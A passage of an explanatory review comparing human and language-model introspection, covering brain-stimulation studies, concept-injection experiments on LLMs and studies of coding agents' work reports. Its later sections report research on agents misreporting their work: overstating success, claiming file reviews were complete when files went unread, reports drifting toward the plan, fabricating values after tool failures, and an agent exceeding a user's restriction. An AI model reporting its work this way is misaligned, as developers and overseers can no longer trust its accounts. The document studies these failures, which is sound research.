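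Fornia and colleagues therefore studied movements that people did intend. Twelve patients kept turning a handle in one hand during surgery, and eight of them said "OK" or "stop" to show whether the movement was going well. Stimulating either of two areas stopped the hand completely. When surgeons stimulated the area that receives sensations from the hand, patients always noticed that they had stopped. When they stimulated the premotor cortex, patients said "OK" in eight of nine trials. Another four patients, questioned just after premotor stimulation, all said that they had kept going. People can evidently tell that a movement has failed only while the mechanism that checks it is working. Without it, they report the movement they intended, much as people drawing with a hidden hand reported the line they meant to draw.

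It is less clear whether the patients given parietal stimulation knew their own intentions. If the current gave them a real intention to move, they reported it correctly, but if it gave them only the feeling of one, their reports were as false as their later claims to have moved. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because none of them ever moved. *Free will debates* objects that nobody tested whether patients could tell a stimulated intention from one of their own. Still, the patients can't have inferred the desire from their behaviour, because there was none to observe. Carruthers could reply that they were interpreting an inner sensation.

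These findings come from very few people. According to Jarrett (2009), in *In search of the conscious will*, three patients had parietal stimulation and four had premotor stimulation, so the comparison is between different people. All of them had brain tumours, and *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that in one case a nearby tumour may have caused the cortex to reorganise. A sudden wish to lick one's lips is also a very small goal, and the results are not evidence about lasting motives or standards.

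### Injecting a concept into a network

Researchers can do something similar to a language model with *concept injection*. Suppose they want to inject the concept of bread. They ask the model to tell them about bread and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. They do the same for many other words, then subtract the average of those activations from the ones for bread. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands roughly for bread. In a new conversation, they add it to the model's activations at the same layer:

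new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

If each list had only three numbers, the list for "bread" might be (5, 1, 2) and the average for the other words (2, 1, 3). The concept vector would be the difference, (3, 0, −1), and injecting it at a strength of 2 would add (6, 0, −2) to the model's activations. Real vectors have thousands of numbers. The text in the context window stays the same, so an outsider reading it would see no sign of the change.

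Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into them and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. When he injected a vector representing text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

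Across 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. But the model seems to have needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just two of 50 replies suggested introspection.

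Lindsey proposed four criteria for introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy:** the model describes its state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the description would have been different if the state had been different.
- **Internality:** the state affects the description from inside the network, not through something the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't simply put the state into words.

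The fourth criterion excludes cases where a model names the injected concept without first recognising anything about its own state. If an experimenter activates the pattern for love and asks a model what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" out of habit and then say "love" because the activation has made that word likely. Lindsey first asked whether there was an injected thought at all, which is harder to answer this way, though he says he didn't demonstrate the fourth criterion directly. He also warns that the models may have made up other details, such as a remark that the injected thought felt "overly intense".

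### Owning up to a word

Lindsey also ran an experiment that resembles choice blindness. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually said it had been an accident.

A model could disown an inserted word by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely reply. So Lindsey repeated the experiment, but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the inserted word. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept only afterwards, while he asked his question, didn't have this effect.

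Since the text was the same each time, the model must have been using something it had computed before the reply. Wu's swaps couldn't show this, because the models could find their real choices in the context window. This experiment comes closer than the other injection experiments to testing whether a model knows its goals, though the goal is only to say one word. It also shows how such knowledge can fail, because the model accepted an injected pattern as its own intention. Desmurget's patients may have done the same with a desire that came from an electrode.

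### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Qwen named at most 13.9% of the concepts correctly, and Llama at most 12.9%. These figures exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which strong injections often caused. Neither model reported an injection in trials without one, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true rate of false alarms could still be several per cent.

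When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Apple was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The models seem to have noticed that something had happened and then guessed the concept. If they had partly recognised it, we would expect related mistakes, such as "cake" for bread. Apple may be Qwen's default word, since the model gave it a 97% probability when asked to name a word.

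The correct answers may not show recognition either. Injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so it will sometimes say "bread" when it has to name something. As this explanation predicts, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer. They also replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word itself, which helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people get a real signal that something has happened and invent a story about what it was.

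Even the detection figures are probably too high, because injections made Qwen more likely to agree with strange suggestions. At many layers, it said that another model had received an injection as often as it said it had received one itself. At one of the settings where this was less of a problem, it still claimed to feel like it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that, so the effect seems real, but smaller than the 53.9% figure suggests.

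### The parts that produce the report

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. The model answers "no" by default because of features in the later layers, which they call "gates". Other features soon after the point of injection, called "evidence carriers", respond to disturbed activations and suppress the gates, which lets the model say yes. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers act on the same gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the later layers, as we would expect from Lederman and Mahowald's results.

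To find out when this ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After pre-training and after fine-tuning on example answers, the model couldn't tell an injection from a normal trial. It began to tell them apart after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the better one. The pairs didn't need to be about any particular subject. This counts against the prediction that models have access only where training rewards it, because preference training didn't reward the model for noticing injections.

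Training can also hide the ability. Models learn to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that the same training teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusal from Gemma, it detected far more injections, with some false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models answered "no", the middle layers leaned much further towards "yes" than they did without an injection. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no signal to report.

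The table compares these results with Lindsey's. For Qwen and Llama, it gives the best layer for each measure.

| Model | Detected an injection | Detected and correctly named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not listed separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, weaker injection | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
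| Gemma 3 27B, same injection, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

In all of these experiments, another language model graded the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by giving models a task with a definite answer. They listed ten labelled words and injected a concept into the activations for one of them, or for none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and they scored only the first token of its reply. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right word 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average. These averages cover only the concepts that each model located best. Without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of trials.

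Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that fetch information from earlier tokens. The "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which word it names. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different word, the models most often named that word instead. Resetting the gate heads could stop the models from reporting any change, even when the router heads still carried the location. So in these models, too, detecting a change is separate from identifying its details.

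### Does the model know where the change came from?

In each trial of his experiment, Lindsey either altered the model's activations or did nothing unusual. A model could therefore do well by noticing that its state was odd, without detecting that anyone had interfered with it. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial to separate these two abilities. They left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

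When they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, for manipulation through the text. Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

This is strong evidence against the claim that these models can detect interference with their activations as such, but weaker evidence against the claim that they can detect an unusual state. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread presumably changes its activations too, so if it can answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", the first answer isn't absurd. Nobody has shown that people are better at detecting interference, and Desmurget's patients described a desire produced by a surgeon's current as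 their own. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

Their deeper objection is that a state can trigger a report without the system representing that state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers got too large. Like the smart heating system in Zakharova's argument, it would report on itself accurately without doing what most people would call introspection.

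Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal change does count as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Their results also rule out the possibility that the models simply detect any large disturbance. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, the models located them less often than chance. The models also did badly when the researchers injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with the concept's name, so an odd word in the text doesn't have the same effect as an injection. But one odd word is a much milder manipulation than being told that you are obsessed. The objection by Singh and colleagues also still stands on one point, because these models never had to say whether a change had come from the text or from inside.

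### Models that report nothing, and questions that change the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability to report internal changes in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. He gave the models questions from ordinary benchmarks. On some runs he altered their activations, attention heads or features, and then asked whether anything in their computation had changed. He compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. He also designed comparisons with random changes that caused similar disruption, and with a copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

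Ferrara measured how often a model gave a stronger sign of change on an altered run than on a sham run, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and over 11,216 pairs the models scored 0.5007. Yet the activations of two of the models did contain information about the change, since a simple classifier that read them could identify altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned for this task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it expressed less confidence in that answer after a real alteration, which gave a score of 0.647.

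Ferrara's conclusion that current open models can't introspect on this kind of change is too broad. Lederman and Mahowald's much larger open models detected many injections, and Zou and colleagues found that models about as small as Ferrara's could locate injected concepts. But Zou and colleagues had chosen the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best, and had told the models exactly what to look for. Ferrara's results suggest that under less favourable conditions a model can easily fail to report a change, even when its activations contain a clear sign of it.

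Noticing an implanted noun is also very different from reporting a state that matters in ordinary conversation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate themselves from 0 to 9 on happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. When they pushed a model's activations along a pattern associated with one of these states, the rating changed in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings therefore depended partly on the activations.

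The ratings were still poor measures of the model's earlier state, because asking the question changed that state. The activation score typically moved by about three standard deviations after the question, and just as far when the researchers asked about the length of the previous reply. In 23 of the 32 combinations, the rating was also more closely related to the pattern for a different state than to the pattern for the state being asked about. So an intervention can show that a report depends on a state even when the report measures that state poorly.

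### From injected words to standards and mechanisms

A model that detects an injection of "bread" has noticed something unusual, but it hasn't learned from this what it is trying to do, what it counts in favour of an option or which steps it follows. Similarly, a driver can hear a strange noise from her engine without knowing how the engine works. The injected state is also artificial, because it appears without its normal causes and models never encounter anything like it in training. How well they notice it may therefore be a poor guide to how well they report ordinary states. For these reasons, injection experiments with single words can't show whether models know their operations better than their standards.

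Atkinson and colleagues come closer to testing knowledge of standards. They had found that choosing and reporting shared more of the network in models that reported accurately than in models that didn't. That finding relied on estimates of each part's importance, so they also tested it by changing the networks directly. They switched off everything that the last round of training had added, then switched back on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. To recover a given share of the training's effect, the inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones.

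This is some of the best evidence that a model's report of a standard can depend on whatever guides its choices, and against the idea that models have no access to their standards. It doesn't show that every accurate report works this way. Atkinson and colleagues point out that if a model reports accurately but its choices and reports share little computation, it might be a "correct confabulator" that relies on cached self-knowledge. The preferences were also very simple.

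Training may let models report the lowest-level details of their own processing, which people can't do. Some networks contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions such as which expert a particular layer had ranked highest for the word "cat". In one such model each layer has 256 experts, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. The models quickly learned to answer questions like this without losing other abilities.

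Unlike an injected thought, this routing happens whenever the model runs, so Geiping's result is better evidence about ordinary processing. But the models needed special training, which fits the prediction that access depends on what training rewards. They may also have partly learned which experts usually handle which words, which a different model could learn from the same examples. The model wouldn't learn what the expert had contributed even from a perfect answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* about software that translates activations into English. Its descriptions can contain enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does.

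Lindsey suggests injecting preferences or behavioural tendencies instead of single words. Researchers could change a standard on some trials, such as the weight a model gives to price, and an operation on others, such as making the model decide by one attribute instead of adding up all five. They would first have to check that each injection altered the model's choices as intended. They could then ask the same model what had changed and compare how well it reports the two kinds of change.

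## Comparing reports of finished work with the record of it

When a person or a model describes a long job they have finished, researchers can compare the description with a recording or log. This is a weak test of introspection because an outsider can read the record too, but the claim that models report operational details well is most likely to be true here.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

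In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the front of the neck so a patient can breathe. They compared what the surgeons said with a list of steps compiled from interviews with experts. On average, the surgeons left out 51% of the 27 actions on the list and 73% of the five decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, 13% of the time.

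The interviews used cognitive task analysis, which *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes for the same operation. The interviewer asks about the goal, the equipment, when to operate and when not to, each action, and the conditions for choosing each alternative at a decision. The researchers then merge the experts' answers into one list and ask the experts to correct it. In the 2014 study, this questioning raised the share of steps that surgeons described from 44% to 66%.

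In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) told three surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible while teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The instruction was meant to keep the surgeons from deliberately leaving out steps, which they might have done to avoid overloading their students. They still explained how to do only 26% to 50% of the steps and mentioned 25% to 43% of the decisions.

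Sullivan and colleagues conclude that practice had made the skill automatic and that the surgeons had lost access to the steps they left out. That seems too strong, because the researchers built their checklist from interviews with the same three surgeons. At least one of them must have been able to describe each step when questioned. But the checklist would be missing any step that none of them could describe, so the surgeons may have left out even more steps than the researchers counted.

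Both studies were very small, and they tested whether a surgeon could describe the procedure in general, not whether her account matched what she had done to a particular patient. Written reports of real operations also leave out steps that are visible on video, but surgeons may omit them just to keep the report brief.

The actions the surgeons left out fit the human half of the contrast, since the surgeons presumably knew what the procedure was for. The decisions they left out are harder to classify, because a decision can depend on a standard. For example, deciding whether to continue a colonoscopy requires a standard for how clean the patient's bowel must be. So the surgeons may have left out some of their standards as well as their actions.

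### One action in eleven

A *coding agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. The software logs each of these actions, known as tool calls. At the end, the agent writes a report for the developer, who may read nothing else.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions (355,942 tool calls) in which developers used agents on their own projects. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The researchers also gave another model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running a command. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and mistaken items.

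These figures make the reports look worse than they are. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. If the reader correctly inferred one action from each claim, the score would be 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13, which is close to the median of 0.14. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how short the reports were. Few developers would want to hear about every file the agent opened. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is only a weak sign that something went wrong.

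### Do reports drift towards the plan?

Agents often announce a plan and then depart from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the work.

They measured this by turning the plan, log and report into sequences of action types. The overlap between two sequences is the largest number of steps that appear in both in the same order, even if other steps come between them. They then calculated two quantities:

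divergence = 1 − overlap(plan, log) / length of plan

repair = [overlap(report, plan) − overlap(report, log)] / length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so repair is (2 − 1) / 2, or 1/2. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

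Across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median repair was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But repair tended to rise with divergence (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich relate this to Lucy Suchman's argument in the 1980s that people improvise much of what they do and make it look planned afterwards.

Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any steps that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log. Repair can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, whether or not agents consult their plans when writing reports. The researchers showed that the lengths of the three sequences didn't explain the result, but this doesn't rule out the effect of the formulas. They could have shuffled the reports between sessions and checked how much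 of the correlation remained.

The plan and the report may also look alike because both are prose. The researchers classified them by their wording, but classified the log by the names of tools and commands. It is still plausible that agents sometimes report what they meant to do rather than what they did, as people did when they drew lines without seeing their hand, but this study doesn't show how often.

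### What agents can say when asked

An agent may be able to supply a fact it left out of its report. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested this on 37 programming tasks. They paused each task at four points, copied the session and asked the agent questions about its work, such as which test scripts it had created and what each one did. They then asked the same 4,799 questions of a fresh model that had only a full or partial record of the session.

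| Who answered | Information available | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own session | 93.6% |
| A fresh model | The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |
| A fresh model | Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| A fresh model | The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |

In one task, the agent found that on some websites, a user who changed her password could get a server error on her other device instead of being logged out. It never explained in its reports when this would happen, which a developer would want to know.

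The reports lacked information partly because they were short, but developers could have learned more from reports of the same length. When a model with the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, readers' accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. Two people also examined a sample of the missing facts, and each judged that in more than half of the cases (after weighting the sample) the report had mentioned the matter without enough detail.

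The agents scored 93.6%, which shows that they could report a great deal about their work. But a fresh model with the same record did almost as well, so the score isn't evidence of privileged access. The questions also came from the record, so they couldn't test whether the agents knew anything about themselves that wasn't written there.

### False claims in work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied claims that were false or went beyond what the agent's records supported, which is a different problem from omission. They started with cases where a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes, and some claims belong to more than one category.

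| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent announced that it was done, but had sent its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for missing sound without ruling out the others |
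| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said that its fix was in a set of changes that had merged over an hour before it wrote the fix |

These shares cover only errors that developers noticed and agents conceded, so other kinds of error may be more common than the shares suggest. Yang and colleagues also checked a separate sample of 435 reports against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. All the developers had chosen to share their sessions publicly, so the rate may be higher or lower for agents in private companies.

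Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when the agent did something, or what the action changed. More often, the agent had edited the files and run the tests, but overstated the result. Similarly, a carpenter may remember perfectly well what she did to a door but be wrong to say that it now shuts properly, because it still sticks in wet weather.

### Four causes of a bad report

A report can be bad because it is short by design, because the record is no longer in the context window, because the model misread a result, or because the model is biased towards telling a good story. These causes have different implications for self-knowledge.

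A short report isn't a failure of self-knowledge if the agent can fill in the missing facts when asked, as Xu and colleagues' agents usually could. Brevity is a less convincing explanation for the surgeons' omissions, because they left out many steps even when told to be thorough.

When a long task produces more text than fits in the context window, the software often has a model replace the older text with a summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 such summaries. Names, numbers and other identifiers nearly always came from the record, but up to 67.7% of the entries listing work still to do had no source in anything the agent had observed or in the previous summary. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend only the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed sending the films as the next step but left out this restriction, and the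 agent sent every title it had found.

An agent can't tell from such a summary which entries record events and which are the summariser's own ideas. The summary may also be missing. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed and agents repeated work they had already finished.

An agent that has lost the record of its earlier work lacks self-knowledge about that work, like a person who has forgotten what she did last week. If it still describes the work confidently, it is confabulating. But this is a failure of memory, and the agent might have given an accurate report while it still had the record.

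*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into the tools that six models were using. The agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value that looked normal. In 26.8% of comparison trials, they reported problems that didn't exist. An agent that believes a wrong value and repeats it in its report is mistaken about the world, but this would be a failure of self-knowledge only if the value concerned the agent's own action, such as whether it had saved a file.

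Agents sometimes report that they succeeded or finished a job when their own records contradict it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of the reports on these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap.

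Brevity and a lost record don't explain these reports well, because the researchers had asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review, and all the files fitted in the context window. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, or that the training tasks were so easy that agents' claims to have finished were always true. The researchers designed their own tasks to be demanding, so agents probably overclaim less in everyday work.

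Some reports that seem made up may begin with a misread result. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. When the failure was explicit in the tool's response, they reported it honestly. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) offers a way to separate misreading from dishonest reporting, by making the failure known to the model and testing only whether its final report is honest about it.

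Whether a model's false claim to have reviewed every file is a failure of self-knowledge depends on what it could have said instead. If it could have listed the files it hadn't read, it was being dishonest about something it knew or could easily have checked. If it never compared the files it had opened with the files it was given, and wrote what people usually write after a review, it was confabulating. Confabulation is a failure of self-knowledge, even though the model could have avoided it by rereading its record.

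Smyth and colleagues didn't question the agents afterwards. Before anyone challenged an agent's report, researchers could ask it which files it hadn't opened. A correct answer would show that the information had been available to the agent. The admissions that Yang and colleagues collected suggest that agents can often find their mistakes when someone objects, but the researchers selected those cases because the agent had conceded the point.

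### Being able to report and actually reporting

Models can report operational details of their visible work very well when they have the record of it. Few people could answer thousands of detailed questions about a programming job from memory with over 90% accuracy. Much of the models' advantage comes from having a transcript, though, and a person with a recording of her own work would presumably improve too.

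Models are much less reliable when nobody asks the right question. A developer who reads only the final report may not learn about a serious risk, or may be told that something works when it doesn't. In practice, what the agent reports without being asked matters more than what it could have told her, because she can't ask about a problem she doesn't suspect.

These studies support only the claim that a model can read back a record of its work. They can't show that models know their operations better than their standards, because they didn't test whether agents could report how heavily they weighed speed against simplicity when choosing between two fixes.

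## How to measure the two profiles on one scale

A fair comparison would have people and models do the same task and then report on their goal, standards and operations, with separate evidence about each.

### Tests that both have taken

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this in *AwarenessBench*. They gave 153 questions to 36 people (high-school students, PhD students and engineers) and compared their scores with those of 18 models. In one task, participants solved a maths problem that mixed necessary facts with irrelevant ones, then listed the facts they had used. In other tasks, they said how confident they were in an answer or whether they knew how to solve a problem. Even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18.1% on questions about their own thinking and by 50.6% on questions about themselves.

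In the maths task, the researchers marked the lists against the facts the problem required, not the facts each participant had used, so the task doesn't directly test whether people and models know their operations. Someone who used an unnecessary fact and listed it would lose marks. The 50.6% gap is also doubtful, because it includes a task about recognising one's own writing. The researchers set people's score on this task at 100% after a pilot test, and people can remember what they wrote, while the models had to recognise their text without any record of writing it. The benchmark didn't ask anyone to report attribute weights, and it had no observers.

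Other comparisons of people and models have mostly tested confidence. According to the review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), some commercial models are better than people at judging when they are likely to be right, for example when predicting American football results, but these experiments often used fewer than 50 examples. Models are also generally overconfident, and unlike people they struggle to adjust their confidence based on how well they have done. Confidence is only one kind of self-knowledge, so these results can't show how accuracy varies between goals, standards and operations.

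### What a self-report has to beat

Researchers disagree about what makes a self-report count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan count a report if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. They tested reports of sampling temperature because people have no equivalent for a model to imitate, and because the setting can change with each conversation, so a model can't have learned it in training. When they asked Gemini directly to estimate its temperature, its answers usually denied that it had one and sometimes seemed to refer to body temperature.

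Under Song and colleagues' stricter test, a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The temperature reports fail this test, because models judged their own sentences no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

The test limits computing power because an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could find out almost anything about it, so no model could pass. With the limit, a model passes if it can readily report something that engineers could discover only through analysis that takes a lot of computing power.

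But the cost rule is hard to apply to the best-known evidence that models have privileged access, the self-predictions in Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward*. One task was to predict the second letter of what a model would write to complete a given sentence. Llama 70B and GPT-4o were trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On kinds of task they hadn't trained on, and without writing any reasoning, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

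An outsider could do much better by giving Llama the original sentence and reading the second letter of its answer. This would almost always be right, and it would take about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the letter. Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access, but their own rule, taken literally, seems to exclude it. The rule should probably forbid the outsider to run the model on the test question, because the outsider would then just be looking up the answer that the researchers use for scoring.

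Llama may also have been doing something similar internally. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by *self-simulation*. Asked for the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount", it works out that it would say "Fuji" and reports "u". A person can find out what word she would say by saying it silently to herself, without knowing anything about how she chooses words. Self-simulation would explain why the models failed at questions about longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Lindsey thinks models predict themselves better because they can use their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of how they process information.

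Sometimes even a very simple outsider does as well as the model. In another experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The original researchers used the model's activations to measure how strongly it still favoured Paris, sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". These were right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. They may have relied on something as basic as how common the names are, and the models could have done the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a similar problem with software that puts a model's activations into words. Some tests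 of this software can be solved without seeing the activations.

Singh and colleagues object that a system can report a state without representing it. The objection would apply even to a model that reported its own states more accurately than any outsider could. But a comparison of profiles can leave this objection unresolved, because it aims to measure how accurate people's and models' reports are at each level and how much of that accuracy an outsider could match.

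### Different kinds of question about oneself

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing what one would do from knowing the mechanism behind it. A model's *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability that it produces output a after text s. *Policy introspection* means working out a fact about this policy directly, such as the second word of the answer the model would give. *Mechanistic introspection* also requires facts about the network's parameters or activations. The paper divides policy introspection into three types. The last column of the table adapts the paper's questions for people.

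| Type | Question for a model | Equivalent for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term policy | What will be the fifth word of your answer? | The same question, before she speaks |
| Long-term policy | Which side of this dilemma would you choose after reasoning at length? | Which flat would you choose after thinking about it for a week? |
| Inverse policy | Which of these five questions led to this answer of yours? | The same question, about an answer she gave earlier |
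| Mechanistic | Which internal steps produced your answer? | How did you get from the facts to your answer? |

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.02). GPT-5.2 also seemed able to foresee the result of its own reasoning. It was asked to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in a dilemma after thinking it through. These predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5.2 has access to its long-term policy, but the question may just have made it answer more carefully. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests the second explanation, because that model spread its attention more evenly over the dilemma when asked to predict its choice.

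They didn't test mechanistic introspection, so their results provide little evidence about whether models know their hidden operations. Lindsey describes an earlier experiment by Laine and colleagues that came closer to testing it. Models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would use in a given situation, and they did only slightly better than chance.

### One task for people and models

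Suppose people and models act as letting agents for invented clients. For each client, they see pairs of flats and which one the client preferred, then choose between new pairs on the client's behalf. The researchers give each client random weights for the flats' attributes, as Plunkett and colleagues did when they trained models, so common sense about what people like is little help. People learn by studying the examples, and models learn by fine-tuning.

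Each flat also earns the agent a commission. The researchers explain the commission but don't say whether the agent should try to please the client or earn as much as possible, so whichever goal the agent pursues is one that nobody assigned. After making their choices, everyone answers the same questions on the same scales in a separate session.

| Level | Question | Evidence to check the answer against |
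|---|---|---|
| Goal | How far were you trying to please the client, and how far to earn commission? | What the agent does when the two conflict and the usual way of earning commission stops working |
| Standards | How much did each attribute count when you chose for this client? | Weights fitted to the agent's choices |
| Operations | Did you add up all the attributes, or decide on only one or two? | The method that best explains the choices, and a log of what the agent looked up |

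Evidence about goals has to distinguish a goal from a habit. If more expensive flats pay more commission, an agent who keeps choosing them may want the money or may just be choosing them out of habit. To test this, the researchers could announce that furnished flats will pay the most. An agent who wants commission should switch to furnished flats, while one acting from habit should keep choosing expensive ones.

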